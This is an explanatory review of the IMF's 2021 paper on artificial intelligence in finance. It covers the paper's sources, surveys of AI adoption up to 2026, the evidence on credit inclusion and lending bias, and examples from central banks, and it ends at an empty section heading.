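# The IMF's 2021 paper "Powering the Digital Economy" on artificial intelligence in finance

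## What the IMF paper is and how it was put together

*Powering the Digital Economy*, by Boukherouaa, Shabsigh and colleagues, is a survey of about thirty pages on artificial intelligence in finance. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors its members' economies, published it on 22 October 2021. It covers how banks, investment firms, financial supervisors and central banks were using the technology, what they stood to gain and what could go wrong.

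El Bachir Boukherouaa and Ghiath Shabsigh prepared the paper with six colleagues, and two IMF departments issued it jointly. The Monetary and Capital Markets Department handles the Fund's work on banks, markets and central banking. Its name appears on the cover as "Money and Capital Markets", apparently by mistake, since the director's title has the usual wording in the published text of Adrian's speech *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Financial Markets and Financial Stability* (2024). The IMF created the other department, Information Technology, in 2015. According to the IMF's biography of Susan Swart, its first head, her job included running the Fund's systems and leading the use of technology in its mission. Boukherouaa worked in Information Technology and by late 2023 was chief of its Data and Economics Division, according to his speaker page for The AI Summit New York. The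 pairing of the two departments may explain why a paper for financial policymakers has a three-page annex on how algorithms learn.

"Powering the Digital Economy" belongs to the IMF's Departmental Papers series. According to the IMF's *Departmental Papers* page, staff prepare these papers on a particular topic, country or region "in a timely and cost-effective way" to support their departments' outreach. The IMF's catalogue puts reviews of the Fund's own policies and operations in Policy Papers, and theoretical and analytical research in Working Papers. A disclaimer in the front matter states that the views are the authors' and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board (the directors who represent the member countries) or its management. For both reasons, it would be imprecise to report that "the IMF welcomes AI in finance".

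On 10 November 2021, less than three weeks after publication, the IMF held a public discussion of this paper and two others, on data governance and cyber risk. The IMF's announcement of the event, *Managing Technology in Finance* (2021), focused on how regulators could get the benefits for inclusion, efficiency and oversight while managing the risks to stability and integrity.

### What the authors set out to do

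Boukherouaa and colleagues aim to give financial policymakers a nontechnical account of what AI can do, where finance uses it and what new problems it brings. They argue that AI in finance "should be broadly welcome", together with preparations to capture the benefits and contain the risks. They conclude that countries need stronger monitoring and oversight because the firms that use the technology, the developers who build it and the regulators do not yet understand the full extent of its strengths and weaknesses.

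These two halves are slightly at odds, because if nobody knows how the technology will fail, a cautious supervisor might just as well want to slow it down. "Powering the Digital Economy" never considers that option. It takes adoption as a given and expects competition, cheap computing and the pandemic to keep speeding it up, so regulators only have to decide how well to prepare. Its welcome for the technology comes partly from the Bali Fintech Agenda, a set of IMF and World Bank policy principles that had already urged governments to embrace financial technology, and the paper presents its position as consistent with that agenda. Its main concern about the spread of the benefits is the digital divide, since rich countries and a few emerging markets had most of the technology and skills.

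The paper opens with a two-page introduction. The second chapter covers uses of AI under five headings, none of them for insurance: forecasting, investment and banking, risk and compliance, prudential supervision, and central banking. The third chapter discusses six concerns (embedded bias, explainability, cybersecurity, data privacy, robustness and financial stability) and includes policy suggestions for each. A one-page conclusion follows. Three annexes explain machine learning, list the risks in a table, and describe national AI strategies, which about 60 countries had by then.

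### Machine learning, with a loan as the example

"Powering the Digital Economy" defines artificial intelligence as the theory and development of systems that can do tasks usually requiring human intelligence. Machine learning is the part of such a system that improves at a set task through experience. The paper uses "AI/ML" throughout because most of its statements apply to both.

Early AI followed rules that experts wrote by hand. A lender's rule might have been to refuse anyone whose income was below one figure and whose debt was above another. Such rules are useless in any situation the experts did not foresee. With machine learning, the lender instead supplies examples, and a program works out a rule from them.

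Suppose the lender has records on 10,000 past borrowers. Each record holds some *features* of the applicant, such as income, existing debt, years in the current job and missed payments. It also holds a *label*: 1 if the borrower later defaulted, 0 if the borrower repaid. Write *xᵢ* for the features of borrower *i* and *yᵢ* for the label. A learning algorithm then searches a large family of possible rules for a function *f* that makes the average error small:

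$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of borrowers, and *ℓ* is a penalty for a bad prediction, which is large when *f* gave a low risk to somebody who defaulted. The resulting function is the learned *mapping* from features to outcomes, which practitioners usually call the model. When a new applicant arrives, the lender enters the same features for that person and gets an estimate, say a 4 percent chance of default. The lender then decides whether that is low enough to lend, and at what interest rate. Credit underwriting covers both the estimate and the decision.

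In the annex, Boukherouaa and colleagues distinguish this kind of learning from "fitting". A statistician building an old-fashioned scorecard assumes the form of the rule in advance, for instance that each extra thousand dollars of debt adds the same amount to the risk score, and estimates only that amount. A learning algorithm can find that debt hardly matters for people with ten years in the same job but matters a great deal for everyone else. The distinction is less clear than the annex suggests, because a neural network also has a fixed formula with numbers to estimate, though it has so many that the formula can approximate almost any rule.

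That flexibility causes *overfitting*. Four of the 10,000 borrowers might have lived in the same postcode, changed jobs in March and defaulted. A flexible enough model will treat this coincidence as a rule, which fits the past perfectly but is worthless for the next applicant from that postcode. The standard check is to hide some of the records, say 2,000, while the algorithm learns from the other 8,000, and then test the model on the hidden ones. If one model gets 99 percent of the training records right but only 78 percent of the hidden ones, and a simpler model gets 86 and 84, the lender should take the simpler one. The annex describes this as a trade-off between "bias" and "variance". Bias here is a statistical term for systematic error, and the authors warn in a footnote against confusing it with discrimination.

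But the hidden records come from the same past as the others, so a good score on them gives little assurance that a model will still work when conditions change. In a Bank of England survey from August 2020, for example, around 35 percent of banks said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*).

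The loan model is an example of *supervised* learning, in which the records include the right answers. *Unsupervised* learning uses records without those answers. For example, a bank looking for fraud may have millions of payments but no list of which were fraudulent, so it has the program group similar payments and flags any that fall outside every group. In *reinforcement* learning, the program acts, gets feedback from its surroundings and adjusts, as when it learns chess. In older methods, a person chooses which features to compute, such as the ratio of debt to income, while a *deep learning* model builds its own features from raw data in successive layers. This works very well on images and speech, but it makes it much harder to show why a given applicant got a given score.

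### Regtech, suptech and prudential supervision

Three more terms run through the paper, and all of them concern the relation between financial firms and the officials who oversee them.

Prudential supervision is preventive official oversight of whether a firm is sound enough to keep its promises. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's *What is prudential regulation?* (2020) explains that deposits should be there when depositors want them, and insurers should have the money to pay legitimate claims. A prudential supervisor looking at the loan model above would ask whether the bank might underestimate its losses and run short of capital. Fair treatment of an individual applicant is primarily a matter for consumer protection and anti-discrimination law, though unfair treatment can also concern the prudential supervisor if it threatens the bank's reputation.

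Regtech is technology that regulated firms use to meet their legal requirements, and suptech is technology that the authorities use to oversee them. A program that spots suspicious chains of payments is regtech when a bank runs it to comply with money-laundering rules and suptech when the supervisor runs it on data from many banks. The IMF paper's definitions closely follow those in *The Use of Supervisory and Regulatory Technology by Authorities and Regulated Institutions*, a 2020 report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB traced the demand for both to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when new rules left firms and supervisors with far more regulation and data to handle.

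### What "AI" meant in October 2021

The paper's date matters for reading nearly all of its claims. The pandemic had just pushed much of banking onto digital channels, and half of the banks in a survey reported by Bholat and colleagues expected machine learning and related methods to matter more as a result. ChatGPT came out thirteen months after the paper, on 30 November 2022, and the two lead authors, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa, then wrote a follow-up. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2023) distinguishes earlier systems, which use their training data to make predictions, from generative AI, which uses it to create new content.

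"AI" in the 2021 paper mostly means prediction (will this borrower default?), classification (is this payment suspicious?) and the language processing of the time. That language processing included some text generation, and Boukherouaa and colleagues list chatbots and report generation among its uses. But in the annex they call the ability of conversational systems to manage a dialogue and keep track of context "generally deficient at this moment", and say that such systems do well when the topic is known in advance. They also point out that only a few of the world's languages had enough online text to train on, which they count as another way the digital divide could widen.

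### How the authors worked

Boukherouaa and colleagues reviewed published work and arranged it by topic, but collected no data of their own. Their reference list has more than 70 entries, including central bank reports, journal articles, IMF and Bank for International Settlements papers, McKinsey reports, a news article and a TED talk. They give no rule for choosing or weighting sources. They cite the TED talk for the claim that biased training data makes a model biased, although stronger sources existed. The list also includes five studies of machine learning in credit that they never cite in the text, even though lending is one of their main examples of a benefit.

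The FSB report, one of the IMF paper's sources, drew on a survey of FSB members and talks with firms. Its annexes list the respondents and give the detailed results, so a reader can check the basis for its statements. A reader of the IMF paper has to go back to the original sources to do the same. This is normal for a short outreach document, but it means that each statement in the paper is only as reliable as its source, and the sources are of very different kinds.

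*Surveys* show what the responding firms were using or expected to use, not whether the tools worked, and they describe the industry only as far as the respondents resemble it. The paper's best-known figure is that 77 percent of respondents expected AI to be of high or very high importance to their business within two years. It comes from CCAF's *Transforming Paradigms* (2020), a web questionnaire by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and the World Economic Forum, part-funded by the consultancy EY and the asset manager Invesco. The questionnaire had 151 respondents in 33 countries, and 54 percent of them were young financial technology firms. The IMF paper gives none of these details alongside the figure. A small sample can still represent a sector well if it covers most of it. The Bank of England's pandemic survey covered 26 banks that held about 88 percent of UK bank assets, according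 to Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*. The Bank left out the six insurers that replied because they were too few to represent their sector.

Examples from authorities show that someone built or tried a tool, but not how common such tools are or, in most cases, whether the new tool worked better than the method it was meant to replace.

Tests on loan data can show whether one model predicts default better than another on a given set of records. They provide much less evidence about what lenders will do with the better prediction, or how the model would perform in another country or in a recession.

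The chapter on concerns relies mostly on arguments about risk. These can show how a failure might spread, for example when many banks buy the same model from one supplier and all misjudge the same borrowers at once, but without recorded cases they don't provide an estimate of how likely that is.

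## How widely finance used AI: surveys and examples from authorities

By 2021, according to Boukherouaa and colleagues, AI had changed investment management more than any other part of finance. Banks had moved more slowly but were speeding up, firms of all kinds were using it more for compliance, supervisors were trying it out, and central banks had mostly held back. "Powering the Digital Economy" does not give the share of firms using AI in any of these sectors, so its ranking is mostly a judgement.

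### Why some sectors moved faster than others

Investment managers had used computers for decades to handle market data and trade at high speed, so machine learning fitted into systems they already had. "Powering the Digital Economy" lists what it added, including advice cheap enough for small savers, portfolios tailored to each client, automated back offices, and more efficient pricing in markets. The pricing claim needs measurement, but the paper only refers readers to a 2018 World Economic Forum report.

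Banks were slower to adopt AI, even though they had been early to adopt cash machines, card payments and online accounts. "Powering the Digital Economy" attributes this to confidential and proprietary data. An asset manager can train a model on market prices that anyone can buy, whereas a bank can't freely give its customers' records to an outside developer or pool them with a rival's. But confidentiality can only be part of the explanation, because it doesn't stop a bank from training a model on its own records.

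The state of the data may matter at least as much. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 72 percent of AI vendors cited the quality and completeness of their clients' data as a problem. Old or disconnected computer systems came next at 46 percent, followed by restrictions on sharing data at 41 percent. These vendors were describing all their financial clients several years later, so their answers are only a hint about banks in 2021. *Powering the Digital Economy* says banks adopted AI because of competition from financial technology companies (fintechs), and to improve customer service and lower costs.

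Firms' use of AI for compliance grew because the rules that followed the 2008 crisis were expensive to meet. In money-laundering checks, for example, a bank's monitoring system raises an alert when a payment looks unusual, and the vast majority of alerts are false alarms. A model that also uses data on the customer's normal behavior can clear some of them, which leaves staff more time for the rest. Firms also used language software to check that salespeople described products accurately on calls, and during the pandemic they used AI to process applications for loan relief. Boukherouaa and colleagues write that AI has improved compliance and reduced its cost, but they give no figures for either.

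*Powering the Digital Economy* argues that most of the technology for central banks already existed. Following Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2020), it attributes the slow uptake to culture, politics, law and a lack of capacity. Of these explanations, later surveys give the most support to a lack of capacity. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main barriers were a shortage of skills and the difficulty of dealing with risks. In the 2026 Cambridge survey, 48 percent of regulators cited a lack of training and 47 percent cited a lack of talent.

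"Powering the Digital Economy" has no section on insurance and mentions it only in passing, as a field where software detects fraud and as one of the industries that use compliance tools. This is a gap. Tech Monitor reported that 95 percent of insurers used AI, compared with 75 percent of all firms, in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK firms treat customers and markets.

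### Expected importance, potential value and reported profit

Most of the figures Boukherouaa and colleagues give are about the future. In the 2020 Cambridge survey, 77 percent of firms expected AI to be highly important within two years, but a firm can expect that before it has built anything. The Bank of England's pandemic survey also asked banks about their expectations. "Powering the Digital Economy" cites that survey alongside a McKinsey report and names customer relations and risk management as the main growth areas.

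The 2019 Cambridge survey of regtech, by Schizas and colleagues, comes closer to measuring actual use, but its respondents were firms that sell compliance technology. The text of "Powering the Digital Economy" calls AI the top technology "under consideration" among these firms, while the title of the accompanying chart refers to technologies "employed" in their products, so it is unclear whether the firms were using AI or only considering it. Either way, the result does not show how many banks had bought the products or whether the products worked.

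The paper's two dollar figures are even further from measured gains. "Powering the Digital Economy" repeats McKinsey's estimate that AI could be worth $1 trillion to banking, without giving the period or method. A footnote cites a 2021 article by Digalaki for an estimate that banks could save $447 billion by 2023. Although 2023 has passed, nobody can check that estimate against the outcome, because banks may not have made all the savings that were possible. The two figures probably overlap, since lower costs would be part of the value.

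Better evidence on gains came later, though it still consists of firms' own reports. In the 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 40 percent of respondents reported that AI had increased their profits, and 43 percent reported no change. Increases were more common among organisations that spent over $100,000 a year on AI, but the spending may not be the cause, because profitable firms also have more to spend. More than half of the firms, and 76 percent of large institutions, found the value of their AI hard to measure. Given that difficulty, an estimate for the whole banking industry made years earlier deserves little weight.

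### What supervisors and central banks were building

Boukherouaa and colleagues rely mainly on examples to describe public authorities' use of AI. They list eight authorities for supervision and eight for central banking, and three institutions appear on both lists.

The Bank of Thailand was already using software to analyse the minutes of financial institutions' board meetings. Supervisors used the results to judge whether a board was complying with the rules and to make recommendations. "Powering the Digital Economy" does not report how often the software missed something that a careful reader would have caught.

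The Reserve Bank of New Zealand was still experimenting with using AI to *nowcast* GDP, which means estimating it for the present quarter from data that arrive sooner than the official figures. Those figures come out well after the quarter they describe, so a central bank has to set policy without knowing the current state of the economy. The bank was working with about 550 economic indicators. An ordinary regression would overfit badly with that many, because it has to estimate a weight for each indicator and even thirty years of quarterly GDP supply only 120 observations.

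Machine learning has several ways around this. One common method, the lasso, chooses the weights *βⱼ* that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(y_t-\sum_{j=1}^{550}\beta_j x_{j,t}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{550}|\beta_j|$$

Here *yₜ* is GDP growth in quarter *t*, *xⱼ,ₜ* is the value of indicator *j* in that quarter, and *T* is the number of quarters. The first part is the usual squared error. The second part is a penalty for using an indicator, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. A high *λ* pushes most of the weights to exactly zero and keeps only the few indicators that reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty.

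New Zealand's model beat comparable statistical benchmarks in early results, but those results don't show whether it would have beaten the bank's own economists. The Czech National Bank has since compared its own model with its economists. The model's average error was 0.22 percentage points and the economists' was 0.21, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).

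Italy's central bank had built a system that tracked consumers' inflation expectations through millions of Italian Twitter messages a day. Central banks care about these expectations because people who expect prices to rise may ask for higher wages or buy sooner. The usual measure is a survey, which is slower. According to Boukherouaa and colleagues, the Twitter indicators seemed to follow the standard measures closely and forecast the monthly survey results better than any other available source. They therefore gave an early reading of the survey, not a forecast of inflation itself. People who post about prices are also not a random sample of consumers, and the authors warn that large unstructured data sets can introduce biases that proper sampling usually avoids.

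Staff at the central banks of Mexico and Chile had similarly used Twitter to build indices of financial risk and economic uncertainty. All three projects depended on data from a single private company, which is a poor basis for anything a central bank wants to publish for decades.

The other central banking examples were at various stages. Indonesia was testing a way to gauge expectations about its interest rate from news articles. The Netherlands was exploring whether AI could detect a bank's cash shortage before depositors rushed to withdraw. Sweden was investigating whether fruit and vegetable prices, collected daily from the internet, could improve its short-term inflation forecasts. Spain had finished a tool that sorts worn banknotes from usable ones.

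Supervisors seem to have been further along. Russia's central bank was operating a system that analysed retail loan portfolios. The European Central Bank used machine reading to flag problems in its "fit and proper" questionnaires, which help assess whether people are suitable to run a bank. Austria's central bank used machine learning to estimate how likely a data set was to contain errors that the reporting institution had to correct. Singapore's project on credit risk and Italy's on loan defaults were still under development.

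One likely reason for the difference is that most of these supervisory tools sort material for a person who then makes the decision, so a mistake does less harm than it would in setting interest rates. Two contributors to the 2021 paper, Ravikumar and Iskender, wrote again about supervisors' AI projects in a 2025 IMF working paper.

### Adoption by 2026

Britain has the longest run of figures on actual use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the share of responding firms using AI rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives a figure of 86 percent from the survey published in October 2026. The 2024 survey had 118 respondents and the 2026 survey had 196, and the regulators warned against direct comparison because the respondents and the scope had changed. A rise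 in use is believable, but these figures don't reliably show its exact size.

Estimates of AI adoption can depend far more on which firms are surveyed than on the year. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which only 21 percent of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The regulators had found 75 percent a few months earlier. The lower figure includes property firms, and across the economy larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. A survey that includes many big banks and insurers will therefore produce a much higher figure than one that counts every small firm.

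The meaning of "using AI" has also changed since 2021. According to DIGIT, generative AI made up 56 percent of the AI systems that UK firms reported in 2026. A bank that gives its staff a writing assistant now counts as a user, even if it still makes lending decisions with an old scorecard.

Of the 105 UK firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Only 2 percent had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

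In Japan, more than 90 percent of financial institutions use generative AI, according to a central bank survey reported in Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026). Most said the technology was usable but needed improvement in all areas. The Japanese figure isn't comparable to the British 86 percent, which covers all types of AI.

The closest successor to the 2020 survey is the 2026 one by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which the IMF was also a partner. It covered 628 organisations: 203 fintechs, 149 traditional institutions, 146 companies that sell AI and 130 public authorities, including central banks. Of the financial firms, 81 percent were adopting AI at some level and 40 percent were at an advanced stage, but only 14 percent considered it transformational for their strategy. The 81 percent is not comparable with the 77 percent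 from 2020, which measured expected importance rather than adoption.

The 2026 results support the view in "Powering the Digital Economy" that fintechs were leading, with 47 percent of fintechs at an advanced stage compared with 30 percent of traditional institutions. The most common uses were less dramatic than the IMF paper might suggest. Process automation was at the pilot stage or beyond in 79 percent of firms, compared with 57 percent for fraud detection and 54 percent for credit risk modelling.

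Regulators were behind the firms they oversee in adopting AI. Twenty percent were at an advanced stage, half the share among firms, and 48 percent were still exploring AI or not using it. Their most common use was detecting market misconduct, which 31 percent were piloting or had deployed.

Araujo and colleagues surveyed central banks in 60 jurisdictions in late 2024 for a committee of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. About 88 percent used generative AI, mostly to write text and code. But only 25 percent had several AI applications in full production, and most of the others had pilots or a few small applications. (The report's text describes the 25 percent as a share of all *applications*, but the note under the chart defines it as a share of respondents.) Economic modelling and sentiment analysis were the largest group of uses, at 32 percent, so the kind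 of work that New Zealand and Italy were doing in 2021 had become common.

Araujo and colleagues also point out that central banks had used machine learning for many years, which makes the IMF paper's word "slow" sound harsh. Both descriptions can be true, because research departments took up the technology early while everyday operations did not. *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026) describes significant and growing interest. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, central bank economics departments rated the effect of AI on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50 percent higher than in 2023 and 2024.

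The newer surveys fit least well with the warning in "Powering the Digital Economy" about a digital divide between advanced and developing economies. In the 2026 Cambridge survey, firms in emerging and developing economies reported higher deployment than firms in advanced economies. One possible reason is that ready-made generative tools are cheap; 53 percent of the firms surveyed spent under $100,000 a year on AI. But the sample contains many fintechs, and firms with no interest in AI had little reason to answer, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary banks in poor countries.

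The gap is easier to see among public authorities. Araujo and colleagues found that about half of the central banks in emerging economies expected to spend at least 5 percent of their budgets on AI within three years, compared with less than a quarter in advanced economies. But around half of the central banks in emerging economies had no guidelines for using AI, while most in advanced economies had at least begun to write some. At the launch of the Cambridge report, Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to make AI part of their work (Seers 2026, *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*).

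## Efficiency and financial inclusion: what tests on data show

Boukherouaa and colleagues believe AI can get loans to people who would otherwise go without, though adoption surveys can't show whether it has. Their case has four parts. An automated assessment costs less than a loan officer's, so small loans become worth making. Lenders can use nontraditional data, such as bill payments, social media activity and search history, to score people with no credit history. More accurate prediction lets lenders approve good borrowers they used to turn away. Cheap automated advice brings investment services to people on low incomes.

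The claim about advice has the least support. "Powering the Digital Economy" cites no test of it, and investment advice does little for a household with no money left to invest.

The cost argument is mostly arithmetic. Take an invented loan that earns the lender $30 in interest and carries an expected default loss of $12:

$$\text{profit}=\text{interest}-\text{expected default loss}-\text{cost of assessment}$$

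Suppose a loan would earn a lender $30 before subtracting an expected default loss of $12 and the cost of assessing the applicant. If the assessment costs $25, the lender loses $7 and has no reason to consider the applicant. If software does the assessment for $2, the lender earns $16. But if the model predicts poorly for people with little data, more of the borrowers it approves will default. If that raises the expected loss to $30, the lender loses $2 even with the cheap assessment. Low costs therefore widen access only if the model works reasonably well for the people whom lenders now exclude. Even then, the borrower may not gain much, because the lender can keep the whole $16 instead of lowering the interest rate.

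Bazarbash (2019), in *FinTech in Financial Inclusion*, makes the same argument about costs at greater length. Boukherouaa and colleagues cite this work as evidence that cheap automated evaluation benefits underserved applicants, but it is a nontechnical review with no test of its own, and it concludes that machine learning "could" make such evaluation easier. Bazarbash mentions one relevant study, in which Schweitzer and Barkley (2017) found that American businesses with loans from online platforms resembled businesses that had been denied credit. This hints that online lenders reach people whom banks refuse, though businesses can look alike in a survey and still differ in risk.

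### Simulated savings on credit cards

"Powering the Digital Economy" states in its box on lending that machine learning "reduces banks' losses on delinquent customers by up to 25 percent". The figure comes from Khandani, Kim and Lo's *Consumer Credit Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2010). They used a large American bank's records from January 2005 to April 2009, which combined customers' transactions and account balances with their credit bureau files. Their model estimated how likely a credit card customer was to fall at least 90 days behind on payments.

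Transaction data helped considerably in predicting which customers would fall behind on payments. Over any six months, 5.3 percent of all customers fell 90 days behind, compared with 10.8 percent of those whose direct deposits had recently dropped sharply. In December 2008, the model forecast which customers would fall 90 days behind in the next three months. Out of every 10,000 customers, 257 did, and the model had flagged 213 of them, along with 106 customers who did not.

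Khandani and colleagues estimated the financial value of such forecasts by assuming the bank would cut off every flagged customer's unused credit. In one version, customers who default would otherwise have first added 30 percent to their balances. With a starting balance of $1,000 each, catching 213 of them saves $63,900. But the bank loses about $136 of future profit on each of the 106 good customers flagged by mistake, who are assumed to close their accounts, or roughly $14,400 in total. The net saving is about $49,500, or about 15 percent of the $334,100 that the 257 defaulters would have cost the bank if it had done nothing.

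The study estimates a saving of 6 to 25 percent in its abstract and 6 to 23 percent in its conclusion. "Powering the Digital Economy" quotes only the top figure. It also leaves out that the saving is simulated and is measured against a lender who does nothing. Real banks already react to warning signs, so they would probably gain less.

Much of the model's success also seems to have come from the easier task of identifying risk among customers who had already missed a payment. For May to July 2008, its average score was 61.2 for customers who became seriously delinquent and 1.0 for the rest. Among customers who were up to date when the model made its forecast, the averages were only 10.3 and 0.7, so the model still distinguished the two groups, but much less sharply.

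More importantly for inclusion, the simulation is about taking credit away from existing customers. Only one result bears on excluded people, and it is discouraging. Khandani and colleagues divided the accounts into four equal groups by how much data was missing, and the model did clearly worst on the group with the most gaps. That group consisted mainly of people with a single checking account and few transactions, the same people for whom the invented loan above loses $2.

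### Mortgage approvals in the 1990s

Boukherouaa and colleagues cite a 2002 article by Gates, Perry and Zorn for the claim that better prediction raises approval rates. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from American lenders, and the article evaluates Freddie Mac's own software, Loan Prospector. The software came out in 1995 and applied rules that Freddie Mac had derived from statistics on past mortgages, so it was closer to an elaborate scorecard than to modern machine learning.

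*Automated Underwriting*, a 2003 conference draft by Gates, Waldron and Zorn, describes the test again. The test used nearly 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought as part of an affordable housing initiative. Human underwriters had rated each loan "accept" or "caution". The researchers ran the same loans through two versions of the software and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. In the table, a delinquency figure of 1 is the sample average.

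| Human rating | Software rating | Share of loans (1995 version) | Delinquency (1995 version) | Share of loans (2000 version) | Delinquency (2000 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |

When the software and the human raters disagreed, the software was right far more often. The human ratings hardly predicted which loans would go bad. As a group, the loans that people had accepted defaulted at about the average rate.

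But accuracy didn't raise approvals by itself. The 1995 version accepted 45 percent of these loans, while the human underwriters accepted 52 percent. The 2000 version accepted 87 percent. When Gates and colleagues ran different versions on the applications from 2002, the 1995 version accepted about 52 percent of those from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83 percent. Better prediction lets a lender approve more people at a given level of risk, but the lender has to decide to do so.

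The article supports the sentence that cites it, but only for one company's statistical system, on that company's own data. The comparison with human underwriters included only loans that lenders had already made. It therefore can't show how the software would have done with people whom lenders had refused, which matters for inclusion.

*Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) provides better evidence of what happened once lenders adopted the software. It compares early users of Loan Prospector with early users of a rival system from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's counterpart. The rival system at first only automated the existing manual rules, so the comparison separates the effect of new lending rules from the effect of faster processing.

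Faster processing saved only about two days per application, and the new rules had a much larger effect. Lenders who adopted Loan Prospector increased their lending at high loan-to-income ratios by 17 percent, and the increase reached borrowers across the income distribution. The trade press of the time reported that the software would accept debt payments of up to 72 percent of income, while manual guidelines typically set the limit at 36 percent.

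House prices then rose. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that prices were 1.8 percent higher by 1996 and 3.9 percent higher by 2000 where the market share of Loan Prospector's users was 4.4 percentage points higher. Households could borrow more, but they also paid more for the same house. The IMF paper relies on a count of approvals, which does not measure this added cost.

### People with little data

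In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used credit scores in the United States predict default less reliably for historically underserved groups. They attributed this mainly to the data, including thin files with little credit history, and much less to the design of the scoring model.

If that is right, a better algorithm won't help these borrowers much if it uses the same credit files, but new data might. This would support the IMF paper's argument about nontraditional data and weaken its argument about more accurate models. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite several studies, including one from 2025, on how additional data can help borrowers with thin files.

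Bazarbash describes how a company that runs an online marketplace can lend to a small shop without asking for audited accounts or collateral, because it sees the shop's sales and cash flow every day. A lender can also start a borrower on very small loans and learn from the repayments. *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 1.8 million loan transactions at a Chinese online bank, reports that some big technology firms had made short-term loans to millions of small businesses. The number of loans doesn't show how many of those businesses a bank would have refused.

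New data also bring new problems. Bazarbash points out that borrowers who learn that a lender counts their social media contacts can collect more, and the signal then loses its value. People who sell for cash at a street market also leave little digital trail, just as they have little credit history.

Better prediction also separates applicants whom a weaker model would treat alike, an effect that "Powering the Digital Economy" does not discuss. Suppose an old model gives two applicants the same 6 percent risk of default, and a better model gives one of them 3 percent and the other 9 percent. The first may now get a cheaper loan, and the second may get none. Whether a group gains overall depends on how many of its members the better model rates as less risky and how many it rates as more risky.

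According to Bazarbash, *Predictably Unequal?*, a study of American mortgages by Fuster and three co-authors, found that machine learning could worsen disparities between groups compared with a logit model, a standard statistical formula for estimating probabilities. It is one of five credit studies that Boukherouaa and colleagues include in their reference list but never cite in the text. Another is a 2019 study by Gambacorta and colleagues of how machine learning and nontraditional data affect credit scoring at a Chinese fintech firm. Both would have been more relevant than a simulation of credit card cuts.

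### Bias and the price of a loan

Boukherouaa and colleagues discuss bias in general terms. They use Friedman and Nissenbaum's (1996) definition of *embedded bias*, which covers computer systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favor of others. One cause is training data with too few people from some group, which makes predictions for that group less certain. A loan model will then tend to favor the groups it has more data on. Another cause is past prejudice reflected in the data. Amazon found that its experimental recruiting tool, which had learned from years of hiring mostly men, marked down résumés containing the word "women". The people who choose a model's features can also add their own biases.

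"Powering the Digital Economy" also presents the opposite argument, that algorithms may reduce bias, because software has no personal dislike of applicants and investigators can test it more thoroughly than they can test a loan officer. This argument seems right within its limits, even for models that nobody can fully explain, because a regulator can run thousands of made-up applications through a program and compare the results. The paper advises banks to have plans for detecting and reducing bias, disclose where their data come from, and show how they will comply with anti-discrimination law.

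As a remedy, Bazarbash recommends keeping race, gender and religion out of the model but available for checking its results. American mortgage software already leaves race out, but Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that it is still less likely to approve minority applicants, who tend to have lower credit scores and more debt. These measurable risks explain most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals.

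Whether this counts as embedded bias depends on what "unfairly" means in the definition. If fairness means treating people with the same default risk alike, the finding is reasonably reassuring. But if low credit scores partly result from earlier exclusion, even a model that predicts default perfectly will perpetuate that exclusion. The IMF paper doesn't choose between these views, but a bank would have to choose one to follow the paper's advice.

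Interest rates also matter to borrowers, not just approval. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) found that Latino and African American borrowers in the United States paid mortgage rates 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) higher than otherwise equivalent borrowers when buying a home, and 3.6 basis points higher when refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $237 a year. The extra interest totaled $765 million a year across all these borrowers.

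Fintech lenders reduced the difference by more than a third but did not eliminate it. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that algorithms may charge more where competition is weak, or to people who are unlikely to shop around. This would be a different problem from bad data. Software that estimates whether a borrower will repay can also estimate how much of that $16 profit the lender can keep. "Powering the Digital Economy" mentions unequal pricing in one sentence, without figures.

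### Economic forecasting

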